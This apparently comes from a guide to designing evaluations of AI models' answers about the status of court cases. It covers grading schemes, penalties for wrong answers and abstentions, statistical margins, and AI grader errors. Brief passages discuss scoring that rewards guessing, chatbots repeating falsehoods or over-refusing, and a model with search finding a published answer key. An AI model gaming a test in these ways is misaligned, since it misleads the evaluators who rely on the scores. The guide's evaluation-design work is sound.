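| Stage | "The judge's order is on hold during the appeal." | "The appeals court upheld the law." |
| Attribution | "The association says the pay figures are secret." | "The pay figures are secret." |
| Confidence | "The appeals court stayed the order on Thursday." | "The appeals court has reportedly stayed the order." |
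| Omissions | The answer mentions that no court has finally decided whether the law is valid | The answer says only that the law is in force |

Omissions need their own grade because an answer can leave out something important without saying anything false. States United's *AI and Elections*, a study of ChatGPT and Google's AI before the 2026 midterms, found that answers to voters were still incomplete and inconsistent even as accuracy improved. For each question, the evaluator should list in advance only the two or three facts a user needs in order to act, because a longer list would reward long answers.

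Averaging the five grades would hide the most important one, which is status. An answer that gives the manager the wrong status but is carefully attributed and otherwise complete would score 80%. It is better to report the five grades separately, with status first.

### Scoring an answer that was right when written

The evaluator should compare each answer with the key for the moment the assistant gave it. If the assistant says at noon on Thursday that the state can't enforce the law, the answer is right, even if the evaluator reads it on Friday. An answer from 1.10 p.m. is harder to judge, because the court may not have published the stay yet. The evaluator can set a grace period, perhaps until the order appears on the public docket, and accept either answer during it.

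Suppose the assistant writes on Friday, "As of Monday, a judge had barred enforcement. I found nothing later." Every word may be true, but the manager still doesn't know that the law is back in force. This answer needs its own category, "outdated but dated". It is less harmful than an undated "The state can't enforce the law", because the manager can see that the information is four days old. But it shouldn't count as correct, because an assistant could then pass every question by giving an old date.

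### Scoring abstentions and needless hedges

An abstention is an answer such as "I couldn't find out where this case stands." Under Vals AI's rules, a missing response and a wrong one both score zero for accuracy, which rewards guessing, just as the exams that Kalai and colleagues criticised do. The alternative gives one point for a correct answer, nothing for an abstention and a penalty for a wrong answer. The table compares two assistants on 100 questions. Assistant A gets 80 right and 20 wrong, while Assistant B gets 70 right, gets 5 wrong and abstains on 25.

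| Penalty for a wrong answer | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 70 |
| 1 point | 60 | 65 |
| 3 points | 20 | 55 |

If a wrong answer loses one point, guessing raises the expected score only when the assistant is more than 50% sure; with a three-point penalty, the threshold is 75%. A high penalty suits questions on which a mistake could lead someone to break the law. The evaluator should choose the penalty before seeing any results and publish the number of abstentions, since an assistant that declines too often is of little use.

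Whether a test counts refusals as failures can reverse its finding. *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (beSpacific, 2025) reports that the rate at which chatbots repeated false claims rose from 18% to 35% in the year when they stopped declining NewsGuard's questions. NewsGuard's press release said the fail rate had doubled. But NewsGuard's June 2025 audit (NewsGuard, 2025) had also counted refusals as failures, and by that definition the fail rate fell from 49% (18% false claims plus 31% refusals) to 35%. Both descriptions are accurate, and which matters more depends on whether refusals or falsehoods do users more harm.

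An answer with a needless hedge should lose its grade for confidence but not for status, because "The appeals court has reportedly stayed the order" still gives the manager the right information. The evaluator can judge whether a hedge is needless from the pages the assistant opened. "Reportedly" is wrong if the assistant read the order, but reasonable if it found only one news report. Forecasts should be graded separately, because no answer key exists until the court rules. Evaluators can then use the Brier score.

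### How many cases a test needs

Suppose an assistant answers 48 of 60 questions correctly, or 80%. If the questions are independent, the usual margin of error at 95% confidence is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 60), or about 10 percentage points. Its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 90%.

Questions about the same case aren't independent, because an assistant that misses the stay will probably get several of them wrong. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of questions by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of questions on each case and r is the correlation between answers about the same case. With three questions on each of 20 cases and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 2. The 60 questions provide only as much information as 30 independent ones, and the margin grows to about 14 points.

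| Design | Questions | Worth as many independent questions as | Margin at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 cases, 1 question each | 60 | 60 | 10 points |
| 20 cases, 3 questions each | 60 | 30 | 14 points |
| 20 cases, 10 questions each | 200 | 36 | 13 points |
| 60 cases, 3 questions each | 180 | 90 | 8 points |

Adding questions about the same 20 cases barely helps. At this correlation, even a thousand questions on each case would give less information than 40 independent ones. For the same reason, repeating questions after each docket event adds less than it seems to, though it is the only way to find out whether an assistant keeps up. The number of answers in a large study can also be misleading. If answers about the same race in the voting study had a correlation of just 0.1, the 151,872 answers would give only about as much information as 630 independent ones.

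The true correlation is unknown until someone runs the test, so a trial with a few cases is a sensible start. More cases also mean more work for lawyers. Clearinghouse's experts spend one to four hours on each case summary, so preparing 60 cases at that rate would take 60 to 240 hours before the first update.

To compare two assistants, the evaluator should ask both the same questions and look at the ones where they differ. Suppose one gets 48 of 60 right and the other gets 52, and they differ on ten questions, of which the second assistant gets seven right. Ten tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about a third of the time, so this would be weak evidence that the second assistant is better, even if all 60 questions were independent.

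### How such a test goes wrong

Test answers can end up in a model's training data. SCOTUSblog links to all its questions and ChatGPT's answers, with comments on the mistakes, so later models may have trained on them. Recent questions reduce this risk. The false narratives in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, after many models' training had ended. Live cases reduce the risk further, because last month's answer may no longer be right. But an assistant with search could find an answer key published online, so evaluators should keep the key private until the test ends. Clearinghouse's summaries are already public, and an assistant may reasonably use one, but evaluators shouldn't accept a copy of an old summary as the current status.

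An answer key can be out of date by the time an assistant is tested. Vals AI asked how many states require hospitals to use a uniform application for financial assistance. The key listed three as of March 2025, including Colorado, and noted that Colorado's programme would end on 1 July. Vals AI collected the answers during the first three weeks of July, by which time ChatGPT was right to name only two states, although a grader following the key strictly would have marked it down. A key with end dates would have exposed the problem. Testers should also check the docket on the day they ask each question, because they can't know in advance when a court will rule.

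**AI graders make mistakes.** A grader may mark "The state can enforce the law" as wrong if its training data includes Monday's order but not the later stay. The evaluator can reduce this risk by giving the grader the dated key and the docket entry and telling it to use only those. The grader may still misjudge an answer. When Dou and colleagues had five models compare single details from two summaries, the models agreed with human judges only 57–74% of the time. Attribution is also difficult. In Santa Clara University's *LLM Benchmark Performance Report* (2026), only two models, both now old, reached 80% accuracy at identifying which statements in news text came from a source.

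Small grading errors can badly distort a low error rate. Suppose an assistant gets 10 of 100 answers wrong, and the grader misjudges 14% of both the right and the wrong answers. The grader will catch 8.6 of the 10 wrong answers but also reject 12.6 of the 90 right ones, so the reported error rate will be about 21%, more than double the true one. Forum AI's graders disagreed with its experts 14% of the time. Their mistakes can't have followed this pattern, which would give a reported error rate of at least 14%, because they put ChatGPT's at only 9%. Forum AI's summary doesn't show whether they more often accepted wrong answers or rejected right ones. Lawyers should grade a random sample of answers without seeing the AI grader's marks, so that the evaluator can estimate both kinds of error.

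A test made up mostly of famous cases can overstate an assistant's accuracy, because wide coverage usually makes these cases easier. Suppose an assistant gets 90% of famous cases right and 60% of obscure ones. It would score 87% on a test with 18 famous cases and 2 obscure ones, but only 75% for a user who asked about both kinds equally often. The evaluator should report the two groups separately. The evaluator should also keep a case in the test if it settles in the second week, because assistants can easily miss settlements.
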